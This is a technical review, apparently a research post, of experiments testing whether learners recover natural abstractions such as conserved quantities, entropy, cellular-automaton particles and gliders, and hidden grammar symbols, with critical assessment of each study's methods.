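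As one reader objected, energy barely helps to predict a gas's next microstate from its current one, but it matters for long-range prediction. Suppose a flat box holds 1,000 particles whose total energy is equally likely to be $E$ or $2E$, and we record each particle's two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates to ten binary digits each. This record of up to 40,000 bits predicts most of the record a moment later. Knowing the energy adds nothing to that forecast, because we can calculate it from the velocities. After a few collisions per particle, the detailed forecast is useless, and the early record gives only one bit of information about the late one, which is whether the total energy is $E$ or $2E$.

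Knowing whether the gas is hot or cold reduces our uncertainty about any single particle's velocity by only about 0.08 bits. Energy is therefore a poor guide to microstates, even at long range, but it is a very good guide to averages. The mean kinetic energy of 100 particles in one corner of the box would show whether the gas was hot or cold more than 99.9% of the time. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the information that survives over a distance, and in this box all of that information is about energy, though there is very little of it.

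Being conserved isn't enough, however, because a conserved quantity may be impossible to estimate from part of the system. For example, a rule might scramble a long string of bits at every step but never change its parity. The parity is then the only thing an early string and a late string have in common, which makes it a natural latent between the two times. But half of the string gives no information about the parity, whereas half of the gas gives a good estimate of the total energy.

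### Counting conserved quantities from one trajectory

For billiard balls, physicists already know what is conserved. Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, try to work out the number of conserved quantities from data alone. A system's *phase space* has one dimension for each number needed to specify its state. Each conserved quantity confines the system to a surface with one dimension fewer. If the system eventually comes close to every state that its conservation laws allow (a condition called ergodicity), the number of conserved quantities is

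$$n = D - s,$$

where $D$ is the dimension of phase space and $s$ is the dimension of the surface that the trajectory fills.

A weight on a spring has two coordinates, position and velocity, and its trajectory is a closed curve, so it has $n = 2-1 = 1$ conserved quantity, the energy. A planet moving in a plane around a fixed star has four coordinates, two for position and two for velocity. Its orbit also closes, so it has $n = 4-1 = 3$ conserved quantities: the energy, the angular momentum and the direction in which the ellipse points. A frictionless double pendulum, one arm hanging from another, also has four coordinates, two angles and two angular velocities. When it moves chaotically, its trajectory covers a three-dimensional surface, so $n = 4-3 = 1$, and only the total energy is conserved.

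Measuring $s$ is the hard part. Liu and Tegmark first rescale the data to have the same variance in every direction. They then add random noise to points on the trajectory and train a neural network to remove it, which teaches the network to pull stray points back onto the surface. Starting from one point, they repeatedly add noise and pull the result back, producing a cloud that spreads along the surface but hardly at all away from it. They apply principal component analysis to this cloud and count each direction with less than a tenth of the average variance as a conservation law. The noise has to be larger than any errors in the data but small enough that the surface looks flat at that scale.

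Liu and Tegmark tested the method on five simulated systems: the three above, a charged particle in a magnetic trap, and three bodies attracting each other in a plane. It gave the correct number of conserved quantities for each (1, 3, 1, 1 and 6) from each of 100 random starting points on every trajectory. Ordinary principal component analysis of the whole trajectory found only the three-body system's four linear conserved quantities. An autoencoder could match the true counts only after they had tuned the acceptable reconstruction error by hand.

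AI Feynman, a program that searches for formulas, found them for 10 of the 13 conserved quantities. It missed the direction of the planet's orbit, the double pendulum's energy for large swings, and the energy of the three bodies. So a method can establish that a conserved quantity exists without finding a formula that a physicist would recognise as energy.

The count of conserved quantities depends on the trajectory as well as the laws. When Liu and Tegmark released both arms of the double pendulum from about 65 degrees, it happened to repeat its motion, and the count rose to three although the laws still conserved only energy. The count also includes trivial constants such as, in their example, a pixel that stays black throughout a video.

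The results for approximate conservation are more relevant to everyday abstractions. For small swings, the double pendulum behaves like two independent oscillators, each with its own energy, so the count of conserved quantities is two. When a tight pair of stars orbits a distant third, the pair's own energy and angular momentum stay nearly constant until the third star's tides disturb the pair. During that time, the count is higher by two, and it makes sense to treat the pair as an object with properties of its own. The infinite-distance limit of the Telephone Theorem leaves out this kind of abstraction.

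Dimension counting becomes impractical for a gas. A thousand particles in a flat box have a 4,000-dimensional phase space, and conservation of energy confines the gas to a 3,999-dimensional surface. Rounding to the right whole number would require measuring the dimension to about one part in 8,000. Covering the surface with even two points per dimension would take about $10^{1204}$ points, and no simulation could run for that long. The energy constraint is also hard to detect. If the particles' velocities were independent draws at a fixed temperature, their total energy would vary by only about 3%, so the method would have to distinguish a 3% spread from zero. The gas is Wentworth's clearest example of a small summary, but dimension counting finds the summary by subtracting from the full dimension, so it works worst when the summary is smallest relative to that dimension.

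A successor, *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022), ensures that the conserved quantities it finds are independent of one another. But it starts from the system's differential equations, whereas a learner in the convergence experiment would see only the data.

### Comparing one trajectory with another

Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić (2022), in *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning*, avoid the subtraction by comparing many trajectories. Trajectories with different energies trace out different shapes in phase space, so a map of the shapes is also a map of the conserved quantities. They treat each trajectory as a cloud of points and measure the *Wasserstein distance* between clouds, which is how far the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. They then use a diffusion map, which arranges the clouds so that similar ones lie close together, and count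 how many coordinates the arrangement needs.

For a weight on a spring, in suitable units, the shapes are circles, and the distance between two of them is the difference in their radii. The radius is proportional to the square root of the energy $E$, and the first coordinate of the arrangement works out as

$$v_1 = \cos\left(\pi\sqrt{E/E_0}\right),$$

where $E_0$ is the largest energy in the data. This always falls as energy rises, so it is a relabelling of the energy. For a simple pendulum, the coordinate's rank correlation with energy was 0.9997, and it was still 0.9978 after Lu and colleagues added a lot of noise to the data.

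For the planar orbit, the method found three coordinates. Two together described the direction of the ellipse's long axis and its length, which determines the energy. The third tracked angular momentum less closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.927. It came sixth in the original order because angular momentum affects the clouds less than the orbit's size and direction do. As with the covariances in Wentworth's network, a variable's prominence depends partly on the units of measurement.

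This method can handle larger systems than AI Poincaré because it looks only for quantities that vary between runs. In a chemical pattern with a 100-dimensional phase space, it recovered the pattern's position almost perfectly. The pattern lay on a loop, so its position was an angle. The method's scoring rule counted this one variable as two because angles need two coordinates.

Another test used the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a model of shallow water waves with infinitely many conserved quantities. Lu and colleagues described each wave by the distribution of its heights and of the differences between neighbouring heights, ignoring where on the wave they occurred. The method then found exactly the three conserved quantities that this description could express. A similar description would probably work for a gas, with each state represented by the distribution of its particles' velocities,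 whose width gives the temperature. But the experimenter would then have done most of the abstraction before the method started.

### Learned variables that don't match the textbook

Neither of these methods trains a predictor and looks inside it, but SciNet, the network in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), comes closer. According to *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019), its encoder compresses experimental data into a small representation, and its decoder then receives a question about the system and has to answer it from that representation alone.

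For example, the data might be a few seconds of a pendulum's motion, and the question might be where the pendulum will be at some later time. Two numbers are enough to answer this for any time. If the only question were the pendulum's maximum height, one number would be enough, and it would be a relabelling of the energy. The network therefore learns a summary of whatever matters to the questions, so whoever chooses the questions has a lot of influence over which "concept" it learns. Similarly, information at a distance depends on which variables count as far away.

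*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) extends SciNet to learn a system's variables and equations together. Its examples include Copernicus's sun-centred model and Newton's law of gravity, and it reports that the correct theories can emerge in the network. Physicists already knew the answer in every case, so the examples test whether a network can find a known theory, but not whether it would learn that theory rather than an equally good alternative.

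In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) had less control over the answer because they started from video. Each frame had 49,152 numbers, although two are enough to describe a swinging pendulum. They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, then estimated the dimension of its internal states from the distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional surface and about sixteen times as many in four dimensions.

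This count is not the number of conserved quantities. It covers states from many runs with different energies, so it measures how many numbers specify a state. Chen and colleagues report these estimates for the six systems with known answers:

| System | Source of video | True count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | Simulation | 2 | 2.19 |
| Reaction–diffusion wave | Simulation | 2 | 2.16 |
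| Single pendulum | Simulation | 2 | 2.05 |
| Rigid double pendulum | Camera | 4 | 4.71 |
| Swing stick | Camera | 4 | 4.89 |
| Elastic double pendulum | Simulation | 6 | 5.34 |

Chen and colleagues round the estimates to the nearest *even* number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, and call the results accurate. Ordinary rounding would give the wrong answer, five, for each of the last three systems. The pairing rule is reasonable for pendulums, but it relies on physics that the experimenters supplied. It may fail for an unfamiliar system, whose state variables need not come in pairs.

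To find the variables themselves, the researchers first tried narrowing the network's bottleneck to the right number of dimensions, but training failed. They succeeded only by training a wide network first and then a second autoencoder, with the right number of variables, to compress the first network's internal states. This is a reason for caution about Wentworth and Lorell's informal argument that a predictor with a narrow channel will tend to represent the natural latent. Even when a short summary exists, ordinary training may not find it through a channel just wide enough to hold it.

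The learned variables contained much of the standard physics, but not in a standard form. With 30% of the data labelled, a five-layer network could estimate the single pendulum's angle from them with an average error of about 6 degrees. Its error for the energy was 0.35 joules, while the potential energy alone ranges over about 4.9 joules. Estimates from the same number of principal components from the wide network had errors about three times as large. A five-layer network is flexible enough to compute energy from other variables, so these results show that the learned variables contain this information, but not that energy is one of them.

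Columbia Engineering (2022) reported that two of the four variables the program found for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and various combinations of known quantities, but nothing matched well. Each time the team restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different.

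Part of the mismatch between learned variables and textbook ones may be unavoidable. When an arm swings all the way round, its angle jumps from 360 degrees back to zero, and a network whose outputs change smoothly can't reproduce that jump with a single number. It could instead use two numbers as coordinates and place the states of a pendulum in a ring, with the direction from the centre giving the angle and the distance giving the velocity. The angle and velocity would then be easy to recover from the two coordinates together, but neither coordinate alone would match either variable.

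Columbia Engineering took the differences between runs as a sign that there are alternative ways to describe the universe. The differences do show that the coordinates can vary, but they are weaker evidence against convergence than they seem. Any two sets of four variables that completely specify the pendulum's state are functions of each other, and the identifiability results discussed earlier lead us to expect different runs to find different sets. A better test would be to train a small network to translate one run's variables into another's and back. If that worked, the runs would have converged on the same state space, up to relabelling.

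The small set of variables also helped with prediction. When Chen and colleagues fed predictions back into the network to forecast many steps ahead, the versions with 64 or 8,192 internal variables soon produced blurred frames or an empty background for the double pendulums. Passing each prediction through the four or six learned variables kept the pictures recognisable for longer, but made single-step predictions less accurate. This trade-off resembles the contrast between short-range and long-range prediction in the gas, but the stability test checked only whether software could still find the pendulum's arms in the frame, so a forecast could pass with the arms in completely the wrong place.

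### Entropy and temperature in simulated gases and liquids

All of these systems have few moving parts or follow smooth equations. Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025), in *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, instead simulated a gas of 500 to 2,000 particles that repel one another in an insulated two-dimensional box. A piston repeatedly compressed the gas to half its area and let it expand again. Whenever the piston had been still for a while, they took five snapshots in quick succession to capture both the positions and the velocities of the particles. The network received two such sets from the same simulation and predicted which came later. It was right 95% of the time on simulations that were not used in training.

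The network first reduced each set of snapshots to a single number, $\tilde{S}$, and then compared the two numbers. For each fixed number of particles $N$, $\tilde{S}$ was close to a linear function of the gas's theoretical entropy,

$$S = N\log\left[u\,(v - 2\pi R^2)\right] + \text{constant},$$

where $u$ is the energy per particle, $v$ is the area per particle and $R$ is now the particle's radius. Kuroyanagi and Yuge also re-ran simulations from different microstates with the same energy, area and particle number. The two values of $\tilde{S}$ agreed with an $R^2$ of 0.995, so the network was ignoring almost all the microscopic detail.

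Entropy was not programmed into the simulation, so this is a good example of recovering a derived variable from a gas. However, the task strongly favoured entropy, because entropy in an insulated box can rise but not fall. Asking which of two states came later is therefore nearly the same as asking which has more entropy, and the architecture forced the answer through a single number. The linear match is more surprising, since any increasing function of entropy would put the states in the same order. The match holds only for a fixed number of particles $N$, with a different scale and offset for each $N$. This is understandable because the network never had to compare gases with different numbers of particles.

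The single number $\tilde{S}$ can't also encode the temperature. Slowly compressing this gas to half its free area doubles the temperature but leaves the entropy unchanged, so two states with the same $\tilde{S}$ can differ in temperature by a factor of two. The network may calculate energy in an earlier layer, but Kuroyanagi and Yuge analysed only its final summary.

In two papers from 2026, learners do recover temperature, but with the help of labels. *Inferring the dynamics of glass-forming liquids from static structure across thermal states* (2026) describes a network that predicts temperature from particle positions in a simulated liquid, without access to forces or energies. Its predictions stayed close to the true values at two temperatures that were missing from the training set but lay between ones it had seen. This is possible because temperature affects how particles pack together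 in a dense liquid. It would be impossible in an ideal gas, where particles are spread evenly at every temperature.

In *Semantic analysis of behavior in a DNA-functionalized molecular swarm* (2026), the learner first built a dictionary of recurring patterns in a simulated swarm of microtubules, which are tiny protein filaments. A second model then learned to estimate the external temperature from how strongly each pattern was present. It tracked a changing temperature in a new simulation, but lagged after sudden changes. The lag is partly physical, because the filaments need time to collide and assemble, so the model was probably estimating temperature from how far the swarm had assembled. In both papers the experimenters told a model what the temperature was, so the results show that the microstates or patterns contain information about temperature, but don't show that a learner would pick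 it out unprompted.

None of these three experiments trained a general predictor on a simulated gas and then found temperature or energy inside it. Training a network to predict the next microstate from the current one would be a poor test, because energy adds nothing to that forecast. A negative result would therefore be compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a better test, the network would receive the left half of the box and predict the velocities in the right half after many collisions, using boxes with different energies. The experimenter could then copy the network's internal state from a hot gas into its run on a gas at half the temperature. If the network relies on temperature, the speeds it predicts should rise by a factor of about 1.41.

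## Moving structures in cellular automata

A gas can be summarized briefly because some of its totals, such as energy, never change. Cellular automata can instead be summarized by small patterns that keep their identity as they move across a grid. These patterns are more like everyday objects than energy is, because each has a position and a boundary and can collide with others.

In a cellular automaton, every cell has one of a few values, and all the cells update at once by the same local rule. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, which uses a square grid of live and dead cells. Its most famous pattern is the *glider*, a group of five live cells that reappears one square to the right and one square down after four steps in empty space. Gliders are derived rather than planted, because they result from the rule without being written into it.

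The simplest automata are the 256 elementary rules. Each updates a row of 0s and 1s, and a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight output bits define a rule, and the rule is named by reading those bits as a binary number. Rule 18 is 00010010. It outputs 1 for the neighbourhoods 100 and 001, and 0 for the other six, so a cell becomes 1 only if it is now 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1.

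From a random start, many rules settle into stretches of regular background, called *domains*. A *particle* is a small defect that persists as it moves through a domain or along the boundary between two domains. A glider is a particle whose background is empty space.

### Rule 18 by hand

In rule 18's domain, every second cell is fixed at 0 and the cells in between are free to be 0 or 1. Each free cell has a 0 on both sides, so its next value is 0 whatever it is now. Each fixed cell has a free cell on both sides, and it becomes 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The fixed and free cells therefore swap places at every step. If the free cells start as independent fair coin flips, they stay that way, because adding neighbouring coin flips modulo 2 gives independent fair coin flips.

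A particle is a place where the alternation slips. Inside the domain, there is always an odd number of 0s between one 1 and the next. If the number is even (or there are none), the two 1s belong to different alternations. Here are three successive rows under rule 18, with only 0s beyond either end:

```
0 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0
0 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

Each row has exactly one even gap, with two 0s in the first row, none in the second and eight in the third. The slip survives even though none of the original 1s do. The free cells move it left and right at random. When two slips meet, they cancel, because the second restores the original alternation.

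The domain's *phase*, meaning which alternate cells are free at a given moment, is close to an ideal natural latent. Given the phase, the free cells are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds for blocks of moderate size because a single 1 reveals the phase. A block of 20 has ten free cells, and the phase is uncertain only if all ten are 0, which happens once in 1,024 times. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore about 0.001 bits. The phase also lasts, alternating predictably until a particle passes. A particle marks where the phase changes, like the boundary between up and down regions in a magnet.

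### Filtering out the background

*Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2018) describes a method that Crutchfield and Hanson developed in the 1990s. The method represents a domain as a finite-state machine, which reads a row one cell at a time and has a small set of states with permitted moves between them. The machine for rule 18's domain has two states. In the first, it must read a 0, and then it moves to the second. In the second, it can read a 0 or a 1, and then it returns to the first.

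The automaton's update rule can also be written as a machine that turns each row into the next. Combining it with the domain's machine gives a third machine, which describes every row that the domain can turn into in one step. If repeating this eventually gives back the original machine, the rule maps the domain's set of rows onto itself after that many steps. The researcher also checks that the pattern is the same all along the row. To find a domain, the researcher tries candidate machines in order of size until one passes both tests.

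Once the domain is known, a filter scans each row and marks the cells where the domain's machine has no valid transition. For rule 18, these are exactly the even gaps. The scan has to run in one direction, so it covers only about half of a particle's width unless the researcher combines scans from the left and right.

This method gives exact answers, but it needs the update rule or enough data to infer it. If we watch an elementary automaton through a second rule table, there may be no finite local rule that could generate the resulting data, so we could not infer one. The method is also much harder to apply to two-dimensional automata. Each filter fits only one rule, so the filter for rule 54 would produce nonsense on rule 110.

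### Local causal states

The second method works from data alone. For each cell at each moment, the *past light cone* $L^-$ contains everything that could have influenced it, including its present value. The *future light cone* $L^+$ contains everything it could influence later. In an elementary automaton, both cones widen by one cell on each side per step. Two past cones are equivalent if they give the same forecast:

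$$\ell_1 \sim \ell_2 \iff P(L^+ \mid \ell_1) = P(L^+ \mid \ell_2).$$

Each class of equivalent pasts is a *local causal state*. The state keeps all the information in the past cone that helps predict the future cone, and no coarser grouping of pasts does. It is therefore the smallest summary that meets the condition for information at a distance, where the past cone is the near region and the future cone is the far one. It is unique up to relabelling. For a single sequence, the same grouping is closely related to the belief states of an ideal observer. Adam Shai pointed Wentworth to this line of work in a comment on Wentworth's 2021 project update.

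Rule 18's domain has two local causal states, one for fixed cells and one for free cells. A free cell has the same state whether its value is 0 or 1, because that value doesn't help to predict what comes next. In the next row, the rule adds it to the values of free cells outside the past cone, which are effectively random. The states still distinguish fixed cells from free ones because that phase does help with prediction.

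Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005), in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, estimate the states by clustering:

1. Cut the cones off at a fixed depth, list every past cone in the data, and put the list in random order.
2. For each past cone, count how often each future cone follows it.
3. Compare these counts with each existing cluster in turn, using a chi-squared test at the 5% level.
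4. Add the past cone to the first cluster that doesn't differ significantly, and update that cluster's forecast. If every cluster differs, start a new one.

With enough data, this converges on the true states. To display the result, Shalizi and colleagues give each cell a *local statistical complexity* of $-\log_2 P(s)$, where $P(s)$ is the frequency of its state $s$. In a row that is all rule 18 domain, the two states are equally common and every cell scores 1 bit. A cell whose state occurs once in a thousand cells scores about 10 bits. Particles therefore stand out because they are rare. Early in a run, when there are still many of them, they stand out less.

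Rupe and Crutchfield compared the local causal states with the domains that the machine method had found. The automaton is deterministic, so the earliest row of a past cone determines the rest of the cone. At depth $h$ that row has $2h+1$ cells, so there are at most $2^{2h+1}$ different past cones.

| Rule | Domain's period in space and time | Local causal states in the domain | Depth of past cone | Most past cones possible |
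|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 4 cells, 4 steps | 8 | 3 | 128 |
| 110 | 14 cells, 7 steps | 14 | 3 | 128 |
| 18 | 2 cells, 2 steps | 2 | 8 | 131,072 |
| 22 | 4 cells, 4 steps | 8 | 10 | 2,097,152 |

The periods matched in every case. However, Rupe and Crutchfield started these runs inside the known domain, so they tested whether the states describe a domain correctly, not whether the states can be used to find one in a mixed picture.

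The domain with the fewest states needs about a thousand times as many past cones as the one with the most, because a past cone containing only 0s doesn't reveal the phase. At depth 3, the earliest row of a cone in rule 18's domain has three or four free cells, and they are all 0 about 9% of the time. At depth 8, this falls to about 0.3%. Rupe and Crutchfield note more generally that domains with free cells usually need deep cones, and so a lot of data.

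Rule 22 shows how a shallow search can mislead. Shalizi and colleagues used depth 3 and random starting rows, saw no distinct objects, and described the rule as chaotic. Rupe and Crutchfield used depth 10 and started from a domain that Crutchfield and McTague had found in unpublished work, and the cells fell into a regular tiling of eight states. The different starting rows may explain some of the contrast, but a picture without visible structure is weak evidence that a world has no short summary.

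### Which particles the filters recover

Rule 54 is the best test because Crutchfield and Hanson had already catalogued its particles. Its background pattern, or domain, alternates between rows of repeated 0001 and rows of repeated 1110. The catalogue has four particles. Alpha stays in place and repeats every four steps. Two gammas, one moving left and the other right, are just shifts in the background pattern. When they collide, they form the fourth particle, beta.

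In runs that started from random rows, the local causal states picked out largely the same structures as the older filter, although individual cells differed. They also covered each particle's full width. Several of the gammas' states appeared inside the beta, so the beta is in effect two gammas bound together. Shalizi and colleagues, working without knowledge of the rule, found that the gammas stood out clearly, even though they are hard to see in the raw picture.

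The match for rule 18 was less clean. Removing the two domain states left more than the particles, and Rupe and Crutchfield could not yet explain why. Once they picked out the states that were both localised and persistent, the two methods agreed well except on how fast a particle can grow. In the worked example above, the even gap grows from no 0s to eight in one step, although influence can spread by at most one cell per side in that time. A filter that processes one row at a time labels the whole gap a particle. Local causal states can't describe such a jump, because they are built from light cones.

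This is good evidence that local prediction requires information about particles. The clustering procedure counts as a learner, and it had no prior information about domains or particles. But it only labels individual cells, and a gamma is a group of eight labels. A person or a second program still has to find the repeating tiles and treat whatever interrupts them as an object. The procedure is also designed to find the smallest sufficient summary, so its success doesn't show that a neural network trained to predict would learn the same one.

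Shalizi and colleagues also tried a *sensitivity* filter, which is based on intervention. It sets a small patch of cells to each possible pattern, runs the automaton forward, and measures how much of the later grid changes. In rule 110, both this filter and the complexity filter make the particles easy to see, but the correlation between their scores is only 0.014.

The complexity and sensitivity filters give different results for rule 146. This rule differs from rule 18 only in its output for three 1s in a row, a pattern that never occurs in the domain, so both rules have the same domain. The complexity filter marks the moving boundaries strongly because predicting them takes more information, but the sensitivity filter marks them weakly. The random cells on either side determine where a boundary goes, so disturbing the boundary changes less than disturbing the domain.

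The same split appeared in a two-dimensional automaton with four colours, in which spiral waves take over the grid. Shalizi and colleagues worked out an order parameter by hand, based on the direction of the waves, and used it to calculate an energy. Both the energy and the complexity filter ranked the walls between spirals highest, then the spiral centres, then everything else. The sensitivity filter ranked the centres first and the walls last. A learner that only predicts might therefore prioritise different structures from a learner that also acts in the same world.

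### Replacing blocks of cells with single cells

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, leave particles aside and look for a simpler automaton that describes the original one at a larger scale. They divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and use a map $P$ to replace each block with a single value. If $f$ is the original rule, they need a new rule $g$ such that, for every starting row $a$,

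$$P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)).$$

Running the original automaton for $N$ steps and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new automaton for one step. The summarising map must also lose information, since otherwise it would not be an abstraction.

To test a candidate map, they run the automaton for $N$ steps on every possible triple of neighbouring blocks. The map passes if triples whose summaries match block by block always produce middle blocks with the same summary. With two-cell blocks and a one-bit summary, there are seven non-constant maps (ignoring swaps of 0 and 1) and 64 triples. With four-cell blocks, there are 32,767 maps and 4,096 triples.

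Rule 128 is an easy case. A cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Suppose we group the cells into blocks of two and summarise a block as 1 only if both its cells are 1. After two steps, both cells in a block are 1 only if all six cells in that block and the two neighbouring blocks were 1 at the start. The summaries therefore also follow rule 128, taking one step for every two steps of the cells.

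Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for rules in all four of Stephen Wolfram's classes, which range from automata that soon stop changing to ones with complicated moving structures. Several of these rules can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question about their long-term behaviour, but a coarse-grained version may still be predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that the chance of finding a coarse-graining approaches certainty as the blocks get larger, because rules at large scales tend to be simple.

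That is weaker support for abstractability than it sounds, because the condition requires only that the summary follow a rule of its own, and the summary may contain very little. The coarse rule for rule 128, for example, is exact but predicts an almost empty row. After ten steps from a random row, a cell is 1 only if 21 particular cells all started as 1, which happens about once in two million times.

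One rule can also have several valid coarse-grainings. Under rule 90, each cell becomes the sum of its two neighbours modulo 2. Over two steps the middle terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_i(t+2) = x_{i-2}(t) + x_{i+2}(t) \pmod 2.$$

With blocks of two cells, we can summarise each block by its first cell, its second cell, or the sum of the two. All three summaries follow rule 90 exactly. If the starting cells are independent coin flips, the first and second cells share no information. Two learners could then adopt valid summaries that have nothing in common, so following a simple rule isn't enough to make a summary natural.

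### Networks that learn the rule

Gilpin (2018), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, trained neural networks on random 10 × 10 grids to predict the next grid of a two-dimensional automaton. The first layer of each network took a cell and its eight neighbours as input, and eleven further layers processed the result without input from any other cells. The networks learned every rule tested, including the Game of Life, with 100% accuracy after rounding. Much smaller networks didn't reliably learn the full rule. Similarly, training on the pendulum videos failed when the network's bottleneck was only just wide enough.

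Gilpin then examined how the trained networks stored the rule table, which has one entry for each of the 512 possible neighbourhoods. Gilpin used gliders only to illustrate how the network's activity on a moving pattern became tidier during training, and did not look for them among the internal variables.

Representing gliders also had no benefit in this task. The nine cells that a network could see completely determine the next value of the middle one, so recognising a glider can't improve the forecast. The random grids made all 512 neighbourhoods about equally common, so there was no advantage in specialising in the ones that gliders use. Similarly, energy adds nothing to a prediction of a gas's next microstate. Gilpin's results are convincing evidence that networks can learn the local rule, but they don't show whether a network would represent a glider when it was useful.

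The concept of a glider becomes useful when the learner observes only part of the grid or has to forecast many steps ahead without simulating each one.

### Finding a glider from two sensors

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) describes hypothetical scientists who don't know the game's rules and can see only two cells, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. A glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to travel from A to B. Each cell's sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the two sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later on 0.0001% of time steps. The scientists see this happen on 0.01% of time steps, a hundred times as often.

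The scientists train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. ARC supposes that the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and then simulates the Game of Life. The task is to find the part of the model that corresponds to "glider", starting from the correlation the scientists noticed.

ARC looks for an explanation of the correlation in a *heuristic argument*, a rough calculation that treats things as independent unless there is a reason not to. If every cell is independent, the argument predicts no correlation. A better argument adds a chain of events in which the five cells of a glider appear by chance, nothing gets in the way, and the glider passes A and then B. ARC puts the chance of the first event at about 0.004% per cell, and so estimates that the A–B pattern occurs on about 0.004% of time steps. This is under half the true rate in the example, but 40 times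 the rate expected from coincidence. One can check whether a glider caused a particular A–B pattern by looking inside the model to see whether those events happened.

Other mechanisms could occasionally produce the same sensor readings. ARC would therefore search for any argument that explains nearly all of the correlation in the training data but doesn't cover the new case. If there is one, the new case might not involve a glider. But this test also flags real gliders with unusual origins, such as those from a *glider gun*, a pattern that emits a stream of gliders. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, so that the glider's origin no longer matters. This resembles mediation, since the two readings should be independent once one knows whether a glider passed.

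Another difficulty is that one can always restrict an argument to worlds without any given feature of the new example that is rare in the training data. The restricted argument still explains the training data but not the new example, so every example looks suspicious. ARC hoped to prevent this by limiting which arguments count, but had no worked-out method.

The scientists, the frequencies and the trained model are all imaginary, and ARC wrote that it couldn't yet evaluate the proposal concretely because its notion of a heuristic argument was still informal. The thought experiment also assumes the hardest part of the convergence claim by supposing that the model simulates a grid, where gliders are bound to appear. When A fires, B fires 100 steps later about 10% of the time, and a network trained on two streams of bits could reproduce that correlation with a simple delay, which is much simpler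 than simulating a grid. More sensors, some of them showing debris in a glider's path, would make this shortcut less accurate and make it more useful for the network to represent a moving object.

ARC's notion of an object also differs from the one behind local causal states. In ARC's approach, the explanation of a correlation includes how it usually arises, so an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry doesn't count as a strawberry. Local causal states depend on history only where it affects the forecast, so a glider from a gun and a glider that formed by chance get the same states if their forecasts are the same. An experimenter has to choose between these notions before scoring a learner on unusual cases.

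### Gliders that depend on the step size

Some automata use continuous values and approximate smooth change over time. In Lenia, one such family, the state $A$ of the grid changes by

$$A_{t+\Delta t} = \left[A_t + \Delta t\,G(K * A_t)\right]_0^1,$$

where $K * A_t$ is a weighted average over each cell's neighbourhood, $G$ turns that average into growth or decay, and the brackets keep the result between 0 and 1. The step size $\Delta t$ looks like a technical detail. In a simulated orbit, smaller steps bring the result closer to the true path, and one might expect the same here.

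Davis (2024), in *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of Gliders in (Dis)Continuous Systems*, tested how step size, spatial resolution and numerical precision affect gliders from six kinds of system. About half the gliders depended on these settings in a complicated way, and some fell apart when the simulation became finer. One Lenia glider, *Scutium gravidus*, broke down at step sizes close to 1, as expected, but also between roughly 0.1 and 0.2. Another glider, in an automaton based on a method for training neural networks, survived at step sizes from 0.06 to 0.67 and dissolved at 0.05 and below. By contrast, where the best-known Lenia glider, *Orbium*, was unstable, making the simulation coarser never made it stable.

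For most of the systems, Davis counted a glider as surviving if the sum of all cell values stayed within about 30% of its starting value. A pattern could change shape and still pass, so the boundaries of the stable regions are approximate. This doesn't undermine the main result, because the gliders that failed had either died out or grown out of control.

The fragile gliders exist in the simulated world but not in the continuous equation it is supposed to approximate. A learner trained on the simulation would be right to represent them, because they help predict its data. But an experimenter who took the list of known variables from the equation would count this as a mistake.

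## Hidden hierarchies in synthetic grammars

Experimenters plant the hidden symbols in a synthetic grammar, so they know the correct list of them. Their list of the gliders in an automaton can be wrong, because gliders are derived variables.

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules for replacing a single symbol with a short string of symbols. Starting from one symbol, the rules are applied repeatedly until only visible symbols are left. The replacements form a tree, with the visible string at its leaves and the hidden symbols at its branching points. Linguists use such trees to describe how a sentence divides into phrases and words. According to *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), these grammars can model dependencies over unbounded distances but are generally hard to analyze exactly. Researchers who want exact predictions therefore use simplified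 ones.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simplified grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates a string from a class label in $L$ steps. At each step, every symbol expands into $s$ symbols from the next level's vocabulary of $v$ symbols. Each symbol has $m$ possible expansions, which are synonyms. The builder picks the expansions at random before generating any data, and never gives two symbols the same expansion. Someone who knows the rules can therefore work back from any string to its label. The planted variables are the symbols at the intermediate levels, which the learner never sees.

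Take a model with three levels ($L=3$), expansions of two symbols ($s=2$), eight classes, and $m=v=8$. A label expands into two symbols, then four, then eight visible ones. That takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 expansions with eight choices each, so there are $8^7$ strings per class and $8^8$, about 16.8 million, in total. Cagnetta and colleagues found that a deep network needs roughly

$$P^* \simeq n_c m^L$$

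training examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. Here that is $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$, or one in every 4,096 of the possible strings.

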